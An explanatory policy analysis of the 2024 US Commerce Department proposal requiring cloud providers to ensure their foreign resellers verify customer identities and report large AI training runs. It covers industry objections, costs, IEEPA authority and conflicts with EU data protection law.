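# Should US know-your-customer rules for cloud computing bind foreign resellers?

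## What did the 2024 proposal require of foreign cloud resellers?

A know-your-customer rule legally requires a business, such as a bank, to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed such a rule for cloud computing. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Department of Commerce, 2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers and to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. BIS allowed three months for public comment and expected to give companies up to a year to comply after any final rule.

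### Renting and reselling servers

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs software of its own choice, whether that is a payroll database or malware. The customer gets something like an empty computer, often part of a larger machine in a data centre, rather than a finished program such as web mail. BIS interpreted the term broadly to include free trials, whole machines leased to one customer, and services such as proxies and content delivery networks, but not domain name registration.

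A reseller opens an account with the provider that owns the machines, buys capacity and resells some or all of it, typically under its own name and terms. The user then has a contract with the reseller and may have no dealings with the provider. The reseller's customer may also be a reseller, so the resale chain (the sequence of firms between the US provider and the final user) can include several resellers.

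Each company's duties in the resale chain depend on whether it is a US person. The proposal defines a US provider as any US person that offers IaaS, including a US reseller. A foreign reseller is a foreign person that has opened a cloud account to resell the service, in whole or in part, to a third party. The foreign branch of an American company counts as a US person, but a foreign subsidiary does not, and BIS confirmed that it would not treat a foreign subsidiary as a US provider.

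### Why resale worried the government

An investigation of a cyberattack often starts from an internet address. If the address belongs to a US provider, investigators can subpoena the company to find out who was renting the server. If the renter was a foreign reseller, the provider may have only the reseller's name and payment details. Investigators must then ask the reseller, which can't identify its customers if it never recorded who they were, even if it is willing to help. BIS gave this problem as a main reason for the proposal and added that it also makes victims harder to find and warn.

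The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* describes how attackers set up cloud accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Layers of resellers shield them further. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) says attackers "often" lease US services through foreign resellers several steps away from the provider, which leaves the provider badly placed to handle abuse complaints or answer legal process.

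*Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a working draft by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), lists resale to foreign entities among the key issues. But the committee found that nobody had documented the overall scale of the abuse well, and that its briefers could offer no rigorous study of the policy options.

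In August 2023, researchers at Halcyon, a Texas security firm, alleged that Cloudzy had leased server space and resold it to at least 17 state-sponsored hacking groups, according to Dawn's *Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups* (2023). Cloudzy's chief executive disputed this. He said 2 percent of his clients were malicious and compared his firm to a knife factory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cloudzy allegedly offering cloud VPS services to state-sponsored hacking groups* (2023). Whether such a firm would count as a foreign reseller depends on where it is incorporated, because a company formed under the law of any US state is a US person even if all its staff are foreign.

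Later evidence supports this. In *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies warned about "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly rent to criminals and do not engage in good faith with subpoenas. The agencies wrote that these hosts increasingly resell capacity stolen or leased from legitimate companies, including cloud firms. They recommended that internet service providers collect and vet customers' identities. But a host that refuses to cooperate is a different problem from a reseller that never thought to keep records, and the agencies published no figures for either.

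### Two executive orders

The proposal carried out two presidential orders, and only the later one put identity checks on resellers.

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order (EO) 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021). He gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who obtain accounts and to keep records of them. He also wrote that foreign resellers make it easier for foreign actors to reach US services and evade detection. But he did not order resellers to check identities, and the closest the text comes is a reference to verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee".

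EO 13984 provided two "special measures" that could be used against resellers. The Commerce Secretary could use them after finding reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign country had a significant number of people offering US cloud services that attackers used, or that a particular foreign person had a pattern of offering such services. The Secretary could then prohibit accounts for that country or person, including reseller accounts, or attach conditions to them. This would let the government cut off a reseller with a history of such activity, but it would do little to make other resellers start keeping records.

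Commerce missed the 180-day deadline. It asked for preliminary comments in September 2021, received 21, and had still proposed nothing when President Biden signed EO 14110, a long order on artificial intelligence that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The version in the Federal Register (2023) has two subsections on cloud resale:

- Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to require reports from US providers when a foreign person uses their services to train a large AI model that could aid cyberattacks. Providers were also to bar any foreign reseller that did not send them the same reports about its own customers.
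- Section 4.2(d) told Commerce to require US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account.

Biden's message to Congress, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tied both subsections to the national emergency over cyberattacks, which had been in effect since 2015. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest during a declared emergency. Critics of the reseller duties later invoked the limits on that power.

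### Identifying the customer

The core of the 2024 proposal was the customer identification program, the written procedures a provider or reseller uses to collect, verify and keep information about its customers' identities. Under §7.302, the program had to let the company form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who each customer was. BIS let each company choose much of the method based on its size, products and risks.

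The company first had to determine whether each customer was a US person. For a business customer, this meant identifying the beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. The company had to use reasonable diligence to check any claim to be a US person. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rules required nothing further.

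Every customer would have had to provide some information, but BIS's explanation and its rule text differ on how much. In the explanation, the minimum list (name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses) applies to all customers. In §7.302(d)(1)(iii), it applies only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and for everyone else the program need only specify information that will establish their nationality. A company could follow the narrower rule text, but it would often have to ask for most of the listed information before it knew which requirement applied.

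The proposal required resellers to collect detailed information from foreign customers. An individual had to give a full legal name, an address and the locations from which they would use the service. A company had to give every name under which it did business, its jurisdiction of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners. Customers also had to provide payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. Resellers would have to keep a running log of customers' internet addresses, with the date and time of each access or administrative action, because a sign-up form can't capture this information. BIS left out one item listed in EO 13984, national identification numbers, because it considered them unnecessary and unduly burdensome to verify.

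The proposal required foreign resellers to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, using documents, other methods or both. Their programs also had to include procedures for failed verification, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while checks continued, and when to close an account that had never passed them. Records of the identity data, the checks and any discrepancies had to be kept for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The sentence on retention names only US providers, but BIS evidently meant it to cover resellers too, since it required their programs to meet the same record-keeping paragraph.

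### The provider's duties toward its resellers

A foreign reseller would have owed these checks to its supplier rather than to the US government. Section 7.303 placed the legal duty on the US provider, which had to "ensure" that every foreign reseller of its services kept and carried out a written program that met the §7.302 standard. The obvious way to do this was to require the program in the reseller contract and stop supplying resellers that did not comply. BIS asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of ending supply in such cases. An American reseller counted as a US provider, so it would have owed the duties to the government directly, though it could agree with its supplier to adopt the supplier's program.

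The provider had to keep a copy of each foreign reseller's program and give it to Commerce within ten calendar days of a request. If there was evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider had to "take steps to close" the reseller's account and, where relevant, report the suspected attacks to the authorities.

The provider then had to end the relationship within 30 days if it had "knowledge" that the reseller had not fixed the problems, or if continuing it would otherwise raise the risk of misuse. The term comes from export control law and covers actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, and wilful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not escape the requirement by choosing not to check.

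BIS's explanation is again stricter than its proposed rule. In the explanation, BIS says the provider must terminate the reseller's account within 30 days of receiving evidence, and does not mention a chance to fix the problem. Under §7.303(e), a reseller that fixed its program could keep its account unless the relationship still raised the risk. The section does not specify when the 30 days begin.

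The proposal was unclear about chains with more than one reseller. BIS explained "foreign reseller" as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. On that reading, a second firm that buys from the first reseller and resells the service is the first reseller's customer. The first reseller would have to identify the second firm, but the proposal did not clearly require anyone to identify the second firm's customers. The definition in §7.301 is looser. It requires an IaaS account but does not specify which company must supply it, so it might cover resellers further down the chain.

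Section 7.304 would also have required each US provider to certify its own program to Commerce every year, submit a matching form for every foreign reseller, and notify Commerce before supplying a new one. The provider's form would have listed all its foreign resellers and the number of foreign customers' accounts still unverified, with a timetable for checking or closing them. Because the reseller forms required the same kinds of information, a reseller would have had to tell its supplier how many customers it had and how it detected attacks, even if the two companies competed.

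Commerce could exempt a provider or a particular reseller from the identification duties if that company had an approved program for detecting and stopping misuse, called an abuse deterrence program. The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training.

### Reporting AI training

Section 7.308 required a provider to report any transaction it had knowledge of, by or for a foreign person, that resulted or could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider also had to require its foreign resellers to report such transactions to it, and then pass those reports on. The requirement covered a wide range of transactions. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.

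The proposal set no numerical threshold for reportable models, leaving the technical conditions to later interpretive rules that BIS could revise as the technology changed. EO 14110 had provided an interim definition for use until Commerce decided. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

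Each report had to give the customer's identity data, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It also had to describe how the trainer protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and any relevant security breaches in the previous four years. A reseller that only rents out machines would have to get much of this information from the customer.

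The proposal's deadlines for reporting resold capacity are inconsistent. Under §7.308(c)(2), the reseller must report to the provider within 15 days of the transaction, or of the day either company learns of it. The provider must file that report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction, even if neither company learned of it until later.

Suppose a foreign customer buys capacity from a reseller on 1 March and starts a reportable training run the same day. The reseller learns what the run is on 10 April, so its report is due on 25 April. But the provider's deadline passed on 31 March, ten days before the reseller knew there was anything to report. If the customer had signed the contract in February for a run starting on 1 March, the provider's deadline would have been even earlier. The provider's deadline is counted from the deal because §7.301 defines a transaction as a proposed or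 completed transfer of value.

A provider in this position would have a fair defence, because Section 7.308(a) makes the duty to report depend on knowledge. BIS seems very unlikely to punish a company for missing a deadline that passed before anyone had told it of the run. But the sentence setting the 30-day deadline makes no exception for a provider that did not know. Counting the 30 days from when the provider received the reseller's report would have solved the problem.

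The proposal set a less strict standard for reporting than for identity checks. A provider had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers reported. If a reseller did not, the provider had to notify it and ask for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. The provider had to suspend service only if the failure continued, and it could resume service once the reseller gave adequate assurances.

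### Penalties

The penalties came from IEEPA. Under §7.309, the maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, subject to adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation was a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS expected unintentional violations to lead more often to civil penalties, so a company that acted in good faith could still have been penalized.

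Under the proposal, a provider would commit a violation by "continuing to transact with a foreign reseller" that had no working identification program. The proposal also prohibited false statements to Commerce, including those made through someone else. As written, this could cover a reseller that lied on a form it knew its supplier would submit, although it could be hard to collect a penalty from a company with no presence in the United States.

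## Can a US provider police what its foreign resellers sell?

The 2024 proposal would have made US providers answerable for identity checks that other companies carried out abroad. BIS asked the industry how feasible this was, but the trade groups that replied in April 2024 wrote mostly about identity checks in general. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include web hosts, data centres and cloud providers, discussed resellers in the most detail. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) raised providers' contracts with resellers. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* and the US Chamber of Commerce's letter (Voci, 2024) contain little on how a provider would supervise a reseller.

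### What a provider can see

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that a provider may have no reason to hold contact or payment details for a reseller's customers, since the reseller signs them up and bills them. Resellers also guard their customer lists because a supplier could use them to sell to the same people directly. The coalition warned that the rule could force companies to rearrange their distribution so that everyone had the information they needed to comply.

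This objection to the identity checks is weaker than it first appears, because under the proposal the reseller would have kept its customers' identity data itself. The provider would have received the reseller's written program and an annual form with totals, descriptions of procedures and some details of unverified accounts, but no list of customers. The objection is stronger against the AI-training reports, because the customer's identity data would have passed through the provider.

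A provider can also see some of what its machines are used for. According to SIIA, it normally knows how much computing capacity a customer is using and on what type of infrastructure, but not what model the customer is training. The coalition described automated tools that compare an account's activity with its past behaviour. So a provider may well notice an attack coming from a reseller's servers and shut them down without learning who was behind it.

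In its own comments, Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" so that providers would have to collect less from their customers (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

### Contracts, audits and termination

A provider's power over a reseller is commercial. It can refuse to supply a reseller that has no identification program. This should be fairly easy for the four large companies that, by the Department of Commerce's assessment, dominate the market, but harder for a small web host that depends on one big foreign distributor.

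SIIA said that existing contracts with foreign customers and resellers probably didn't cover the AI-training reports, so providers would have to renegotiate them and business would suffer in the meantime. Providers would only have to do this once, and BIS expected to give companies up to a year. SIIA also worried that many foreign customers would not want to disclose how they train their models, whatever the contract said, and that problem would last longer.

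It is much harder to find out whether a reseller follows its written program. The proposal did not require providers to audit their resellers. Commerce could assess a US provider and request an audit of its program. For a foreign reseller, it could inspect the written program and tell the provider what to get fixed, but this would not prove that the reseller checks its customers properly.

This leaves "ensure" in §7.303 with two plausible meanings. A provider might satisfy it by putting the duty in the contract, collecting the reseller's program and acting on any evidence of failure. Or it might have to test its resellers' checks regularly. Almost any provider could do the first, but regular testing could require staff or contractors in dozens of countries. Given the penalties, cautious companies would lean toward testing.

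The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for "safe harbors", conditions under which Commerce would treat a company as compliant. It cited a communications rule that lets television distributors rely on programme makers' certifications unless they know, or should know, that these are false. The coalition wanted safe harbors for providers' checks on their own customers, but a similar rule would suit checks by resellers even better, because the provider has no direct contact with a reseller's customers.

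BIS had also asked about the difficulties of ending a reseller relationship. None of the four trade groups addressed the question, although ending the relationship may be the hardest part of the duty in practice. When a provider closes a reseller's account, every customer on it loses service. If the reseller hosts hospitals or shops alongside one attacker, the provider has good reason to hesitate, and the proposal had no procedure for moving innocent customers elsewhere.

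### How far down the chain?

Suppose a US provider rents servers to Alpha, a foreign reseller. Alpha rents some of them to Beta, another foreign company, and Beta rents one to a user who launches an attack. Alpha would have had to identify Beta. Whether anyone would have had to identify the user depends on whether Beta also counted as a "foreign reseller" under the rules.

BIS's explanation would exclude Beta because it has no account with a US provider. The looser definition in §7.301 could include Beta, because it defines an IaaS account as a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS in which someone records the transactions, and Beta's dealings with Alpha fit that description. Section 7.303 also applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell their products, and a provider could enable Beta's sales without a contract with it.

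The rule's wording would normally count for more than the explanation, so on the text alone the case for covering Beta is stronger than the case for leaving it out. But the remedies don't fit Beta, because the provider must close the reseller's account and end the relationship, and it has neither with Beta. It could only drop Alpha or ask Alpha to drop Beta. It would also have to list Beta among its foreign resellers and file an annual form for it, even if it had never heard of the company.

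BIS could have solved this by requiring each reseller to impose the same terms on any reseller it supplied. Without that requirement, the narrower reading leaves a gap whenever one reseller supplies another. Investigators would get Beta's name and owners from Alpha, but to identify Beta's users they would depend on whatever records Beta had chosen to keep. The White House had complained in 2023 about resellers several steps removed from the provider.

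It is also unclear where reselling ends and building a new product begins. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that a company renting servers to run a website where people upload their CVs could count as a reseller. It asked BIS to exclude firms that use rented capacity to make a different kind of service, which seems reasonable. It also asked BIS to count only resale that the provider had expressly authorized, which would be a mistake. A reseller with something to hide would probably open an ordinary account and resell the capacity without telling the provider, and the rule would not cover it.

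### What would it cost?

The Department of Commerce estimated that the whole proposal would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide largely because Commerce did not know how many companies it would be regulating. It assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and added 1,812 telecommunications resellers for the high one, though it thought most of those resellers probably did not resell cloud services.

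Commerce assumed that each provider with foreign resellers would spend a one-time 130 hours of staff time, costing $15,730, teaching them the rules and helping them set up programs. It used the same figure however many resellers a provider had. A provider with ten could spend 13 hours on each, but one with 1,000 would have less than eight minutes and about $16 for each. Commerce assumed another 28 to 80 hours a year for handling all the resellers' paperwork and the AI-training reports. Even with 80 hours, a provider with 1,000 resellers would have less than five minutes a year per reseller to collect a form, read it and send it on.

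Nobody has shown whether 1,000 is a realistic number. Commerce said it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as proprietary, but it guessed that roughly half of US providers had at least one. The trade groups criticized the cost estimates but did not supply a count either, although their members have the information.

Commerce also left out the resellers' own costs, because they would fall on foreign companies. Based on Commerce's figures for American firms, a reseller would spend roughly $11,200 on learning the rules and writing a program, then at least $8,800 a year on running and updating it. For a thousand resellers, that is at least $8.8 million a year, over 30 times the low estimate for the whole US industry. Wages are lower in many countries, but resellers would presumably pass some of the cost on in their prices. BIS could have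 reduced the cost by clearly letting foreign resellers adopt their supplier's program, as it proposed for American ones. This would also have given the provider a single standard to check.

The industry's estimates were far higher:

| Item | Department of Commerce | Industry figure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 (Internet Infrastructure Coalition) |
| Setting up one program | $9,440 | Over $1 million for a smaller company (Internet Infrastructure Coalition) |
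| One identity check | $39 | $500 to $4,500 at banks (Internet Infrastructure Coalition) |
| Annual cost to US industry | $270,672 to $171.7 million | $2.5 billion (SIIA) |

The figures based on banks deserve the least weight. SIIA took the share of revenue that American banks spent on know-your-customer compliance in 2019, about 5.2 percent, and applied it to the US IaaS industry's $48.6 billion in revenue. But in the same comments, SIIA argued that opening a bank account and opening a cloud account are too different to compare easily. The $1 million estimate is more relevant because it comes from a company in the business, but the coalition did not name the member or break down the figure.

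Commerce reached its $39 figure by assuming that a check takes 20 minutes. That may be about right for an individual with a passport and a credit card, but it is hard to believe for a company with several foreign owners, each of whom the reseller must also verify. Commerce's figures for supervising resellers also look too low for any provider with more than a few dozen, but it is impossible to say by how much without a count of resellers.

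### The case for making resellers keep records

Investigators can learn who rented a server only if someone records it, and the reseller is the company that deals with the user. The provider is the only company in the chain that US authorities can easily reach and that the reseller depends on. If the provider doesn't require a reseller with no US presence to keep these records, it is hard to see who else could.

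The Funnull case shows how unsupervised resale can help scammers. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in 2025, after it had reportedly bought internet addresses in bulk from US cloud companies and resold them to scammers. Sanctions forbid American companies to deal with a firm only after the government has investigated it, whereas a know-your-customer rule would have applied from the first sale.

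Even so, an identification program probably would not have changed Funnull's behaviour. A firm that knowingly sells to criminals can write a good program and ignore it, or fill its records with invented names. The provider's duty to drop a reseller on evidence of abuse would have been more useful, since it would have obliged the cloud companies to act on complaints well before the Treasury did. Identification programs would help most with honest resellers that have never recorded who their customers are. No source gives a figure for how much abuse passes through such resellers.

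### Would identity checks stop attackers?

The trade groups mainly objected that determined attackers would get past the checks. They could use false or stolen identities, go through front companies, take over other people's machines, or rent from a provider outside the United States. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid its activity behind routers and cameras it had taken over. Identity checks on cloud customers do nothing about attacks of that kind. Voci added that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others on the network, so a record that investigators request weeks later can't stop such an attack.

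All four groups relied on a September 2023 report from NSTAC, the President's telecommunications advisory committee. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the committee's finding that verifying foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. The committee also warned that the market in fraudulent identities would grow to meet attackers' demand.

The NSTAC report is less decisive on resellers than the trade groups suggested. NSTAC was judging the 2021 executive order, including its requirement for national identification numbers, which BIS later dropped. The order that put identity checks on foreign resellers came a month after the report. NSTAC had no rigorous studies to draw on, so its conclusion is the informed opinion of a committee of industry executives. It recommended developing best practices against abuse first and considering identity checks afterwards,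 so it did not rule them out.

Supporters can reply that an identity check is useful even if some attackers get past it. If attackers have to buy identities, they pay for something they now often get free, and they may make a mistake with each purchase. A false name also comes with a payment method and a log of internet addresses, which investigators can compare across accounts. SIIA argued instead that false identities would make attackers harder to find. That could happen if investigators assumed the names were real, but where a reseller now keeps no records, even a false name with a genuine payment trail would give them more to work with.

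How well the checks work probably depends on the attacker. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called them a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors. It also expected some attackers to sign up through American intermediaries or pose as Americans, because the rule would require closer scrutiny of foreign customers. An ordinary fraudster with less money and patience might give up or go elsewhere. Neither side measured any of this, and the Department of Commerce admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

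### Watching behaviour instead

The industry preferred the proposal's alternative to identity checks, the abuse deterrence program. Under §7.306, a company seeking this exemption would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims. It would watch for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Senior management would have to approve the program, and the company would have to supervise its resellers effectively. In deciding on an exemption, Commerce would also consider whether the company cooperated with investigators and shared threat data through an industry consortium.

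Abuse deterrence is attractive to a provider with foreign resellers because it relies on the behaviour of the provider's own machines, which the provider can see. It works the same way whether the user's name is true, false or unknown. CCIA said that leading providers already did much of this. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted BIS to make abuse deterrence the default and identity checks the fallback. It suggested that a good consortium might attract providers from allied countries, which would extend the system abroad without legal compulsion.

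But the exemption was risky to rely on. CCIA complained that Commerce could revoke it at any time, without notice or appeal. A provider that lost it would immediately be in breach because it had no identification program, possibly after spending a great deal on qualifying for the exemption. CCIA expected many companies to choose identity checks for this reason, even if they thought them less effective. The Institute for Security and Technology asked that providers get a chance to fix problems before revocation. Voci asked for written reasons, an appeal and at least two years to set up identity checks after a decision.

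Quick revocation has some merit when an exempt reseller turns out to be helping attackers. But a provider whose system only needs improvement doesn't have to be treated the same way, and BIS could easily have written separate procedures.

Commerce also had to grant the exemption one reseller at a time, finding that each foreign reseller followed good security practice before its supplier could stop requiring an identification program from it. A provider with hundreds of resellers could need hundreds of applications, each involving consultation with four other departments and agencies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a provider's exemption to cover all its resellers automatically. It also doubted that the alternative was any less burdensome, since a company can look for suspicious identity documents only if it collects them.

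No exemption covered the AI-training reports, so a reseller that rented out enough computing power for such training runs would have needed a way to identify those customers anyway.

Abuse deterrence can also stop an attack without identifying the customer behind it. A provider that detects an attack and shuts down the server protects the victim, possibly faster than any identity check could. But if the customer rented the server through a reseller that kept no records, investigators still don't know who it was, and the same person can rent another server the next day. The proposal's stated purposes included preventing misuse and giving law enforcement records to request. An exemption for resellers would serve the second purpose only if Commerce required exempt resellers to keep at least basic customer records.

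## Does US law reach foreign resellers, and what would the duty cost abroad?

The 2024 proposal would have bound foreign resellers mainly through their US suppliers. IEEPA covers people and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". That clearly includes an American supplier, but it may not include a French hosting company with no American staff or assets. So Commerce proposed to regulate the supplier, which would probably also have faced any penalty if the French company failed to check its customers.

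Commerce might have claimed power over foreign resellers directly, since the servers they rent are often American property, but it would have struggled to collect a fine in France. Parts of the rule do address resellers directly. Under §7.302(d), foreign resellers "must" collect the listed customer information and use reasonable diligence, but §7.303 makes the US provider responsible for ensuring that they do. Under §7.308(e), BIS could also ask a foreign reseller for more information about an AI training run, though the deadline for answering applied only to US providers.

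### American-owned clouds abroad

Commerce left foreign subsidiaries out of the definition of a US provider after companies objected in 2021. The companies argued that Executive Order 13984 dealt with threats from US cloud products, not from products that foreign subsidiaries offer.

How much this leaves uncovered depends on who owns the machines. The proposal defined a US product as one that a US person owns or that operates on US territory. If an Irish subsidiary resells capacity from its American parent, it is probably a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to ensure that the subsidiary identifies its customers. If the subsidiary owns a data centre in Ireland, its product is apparently not a US product, so neither the subsidiary nor the resellers that buy from it would have to identify their customers.

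An American company could therefore avoid the rule by moving its foreign customers to a subsidiary of this kind. The proposal's definition of a transaction mentioned arrangements designed for evasion, but only of the special measures against particular countries and persons. Commerce did not estimate how much capacity foreign subsidiaries own.

The gap matters less for cyberattacks than for AI. Commerce was worried about attackers who hide behind American infrastructure, and an attack from a server in Ireland doesn't do that, but a model trained in Ireland is just as capable as one trained in the United States.

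### Data on Americans

CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both argued that the proposal exceeded IEEPA in two ways. First, a provider has to verify its foreign customers but can't identify them without checking every customer, so it will collect data on Americans too. IEEPA covers only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. No foreign party has an interest when an American company rents a server to an American, so Commerce would be regulating sales that Congress left outside the statute.

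The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, argued in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that thousands of providers would hold personal data worth stealing.

Providers had to check any claim to be American, so a cautious provider would probably ask Americans for documents as well, even though the Department of Commerce required verification only of foreign customers and foreign owners. The department also asked whether it should require secure deletion of the data on accounts that only Americans owned and used.

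A better legal reply is that a power to regulate foreign transactions would be of little use if the government couldn't make companies find out which transactions are foreign. American companies already screen their customers, including Americans, to comply with sanctions presidents have imposed under IEEPA. The statute also lets the President require records of the transactions it covers.

CCIA relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about the Iran hostage crisis. The Court said that Americans' legal claims against Iran were not in themselves transactions in foreign property. Such claims are quite different from server rentals, and the Court upheld the President's suspension of them anyway.

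CCIA's argument is weakest against the reseller duty. CCIA complained that foreign resellers would have to collect data on "transactions involving only U.S. persons", but a sale by a foreign reseller always involves a foreign person. A court could agree with CCIA about an American provider's American customers and still uphold the duty on resellers.

### Content delivery and "informational materials"

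CCIA's second argument relies on an exception in IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. §1702(b)(3), which bars the President from regulating the import or export of information or informational materials, even indirectly. The exception, as published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and lists films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds as examples. BIS had said that its rule covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, as well as proxies and the services that translate domain names into internet addresses. All of these carry information across borders, so CCIA concluded that a rule on who may use them would indirectly regulate the information itself. The coalition added that identity checks would make it more expensive to serve people abroad.

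The natural reply is that the proposal regulated customers and not content, since a customer that had identified itself could publish whatever it liked. Renting a processor to train a model or run malware also has little in common with exporting a film.

But the exception is broad, and courts have used it against Commerce before. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked restrictions on TikTok that would have barred American companies from providing hosting and content delivery for the app, finding that the restrictions probably violated this exception. The rulings were preliminary, and the restrictions would have shut down a whole service, whereas an identity check would not. Still, a foreign publisher who refused to give a name could lose access, and the coalition was especially worried about people under repressive governments.

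The U.S. Code also limits the exception, which does not protect exports that certain other laws control. That limit is little help to Commerce here, because most of what passes through a content delivery network is not under export control. Commerce could have avoided most of the risk by dropping content delivery, proxies and domain name services from its definition. The definition would still have covered rented servers, which account for most of the concern about resellers.

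### The 2026 tariff ruling

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, is the most important recent ruling on IEEPA, but it has limited bearing on cloud computing. The Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs, because a tariff is a tax and nothing in IEEPA's list of powers lets the President raise revenue. An identity check raises no revenue, so the holding does not apply to it. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) called the holding "narrow, but significant".

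Some of the Court's reasoning helps Commerce a little. The majority described IEEPA's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and an American provider that sells to a foreign reseller fits the second description. But the Court was not ruling on record-keeping, and it expressly declined to set out the limits of the President's power over imports.

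Opponents might prefer Chief Justice Roberts's separate argument, under the major questions doctrine, that a president needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic importance. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The economic stakes are also much smaller here. Roberts compared the tariffs with a $430 billion student loan programme and a climate rule that would have cost "billions of dollars". SIIA's disputed estimate of $2.5 billion a year might just reach the bottom of that range, but Commerce's highest figure, $171.7 million, would not.

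The Court also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", which makes it a poor foundation for either side's case.

### Objections to the AI reports

The coalition also objected to BIS's plan to use later "interpretive rules" to define which AI models' training must be reported. It argued that an agency can skip public comment only when it explains an existing duty, whereas this definition would determine who had a duty to report. That seems right, especially since BIS said the definition would be binding. BIS could have fixed the problem by seeking public comment on the definition before anyone had to report.

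In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations asked Commerce to clarify how the reports would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what cloud companies can tell the government about their customers without legal process. A provider that forwarded a reseller's report would be giving Commerce customer data without a subpoena. The associations did not claim that the act forbade the reports.

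### A reseller in the European Union

If the French hosting company rents some of its American servers to a freelance designer in Spain, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the designer's name, address, card number and IP addresses. The company needs a legal basis for collecting them. The GDPR accepts a "legal obligation" as a basis only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American rule does not qualify. The company would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse.

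It would also have to collect no more than it needs for that purpose. CCIA based its objection on this principle, called data minimization, but wrote only one sentence about it and did not say which items would be excessive. Commerce, just as briefly, said it had tried to make the rule consistent with foreign law, either because the information was not protected or because collecting it "falls into relevant exemptions". The first reason can't be right for the designer, whose name and address are personal data. The second may be right, but Commerce did not name an exemption.

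The company probably holds the designer's name, email address and payment details for billing. It would have more trouble justifying a log of every access, kept for two years after the account closes, mainly so that American investigators can ask for it. Commerce reduced the conflict with local law by dropping national identification numbers and requiring limits on who could see the records. But it made no exception for data that local law forbids a reseller to collect. If a French regulator objected to the log, the company would have to break French law or risk losing its supplier.

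Sending the data to the American provider is a smaller problem, because most of it would stay in France. The provider would see a customer's identity mainly in an AI-training report, and few freelance designers train models large enough to require one. When a large company does, the GDPR protects the details of its individual owners but not those of the company itself.

In their joint letter, the associations also feared that customers would see the identity checks as data collection for the police, and that this would add to tensions over the European Commission's decision that American data protections are adequate. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets EU companies send personal data to participating American firms, depends on that decision.

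### Would customers leave?

The coalition predicted that foreign customers would move to non-US providers, which could offer lower prices and ask fewer questions. It expected business customers to be most likely to leave, because they would have to disclose their owners. The Consumer Choice Center went further and predicted that most Americans would stop using domestic services. Neither group offered data on customers switching, nor did the joint letter, which made a milder version of the argument.

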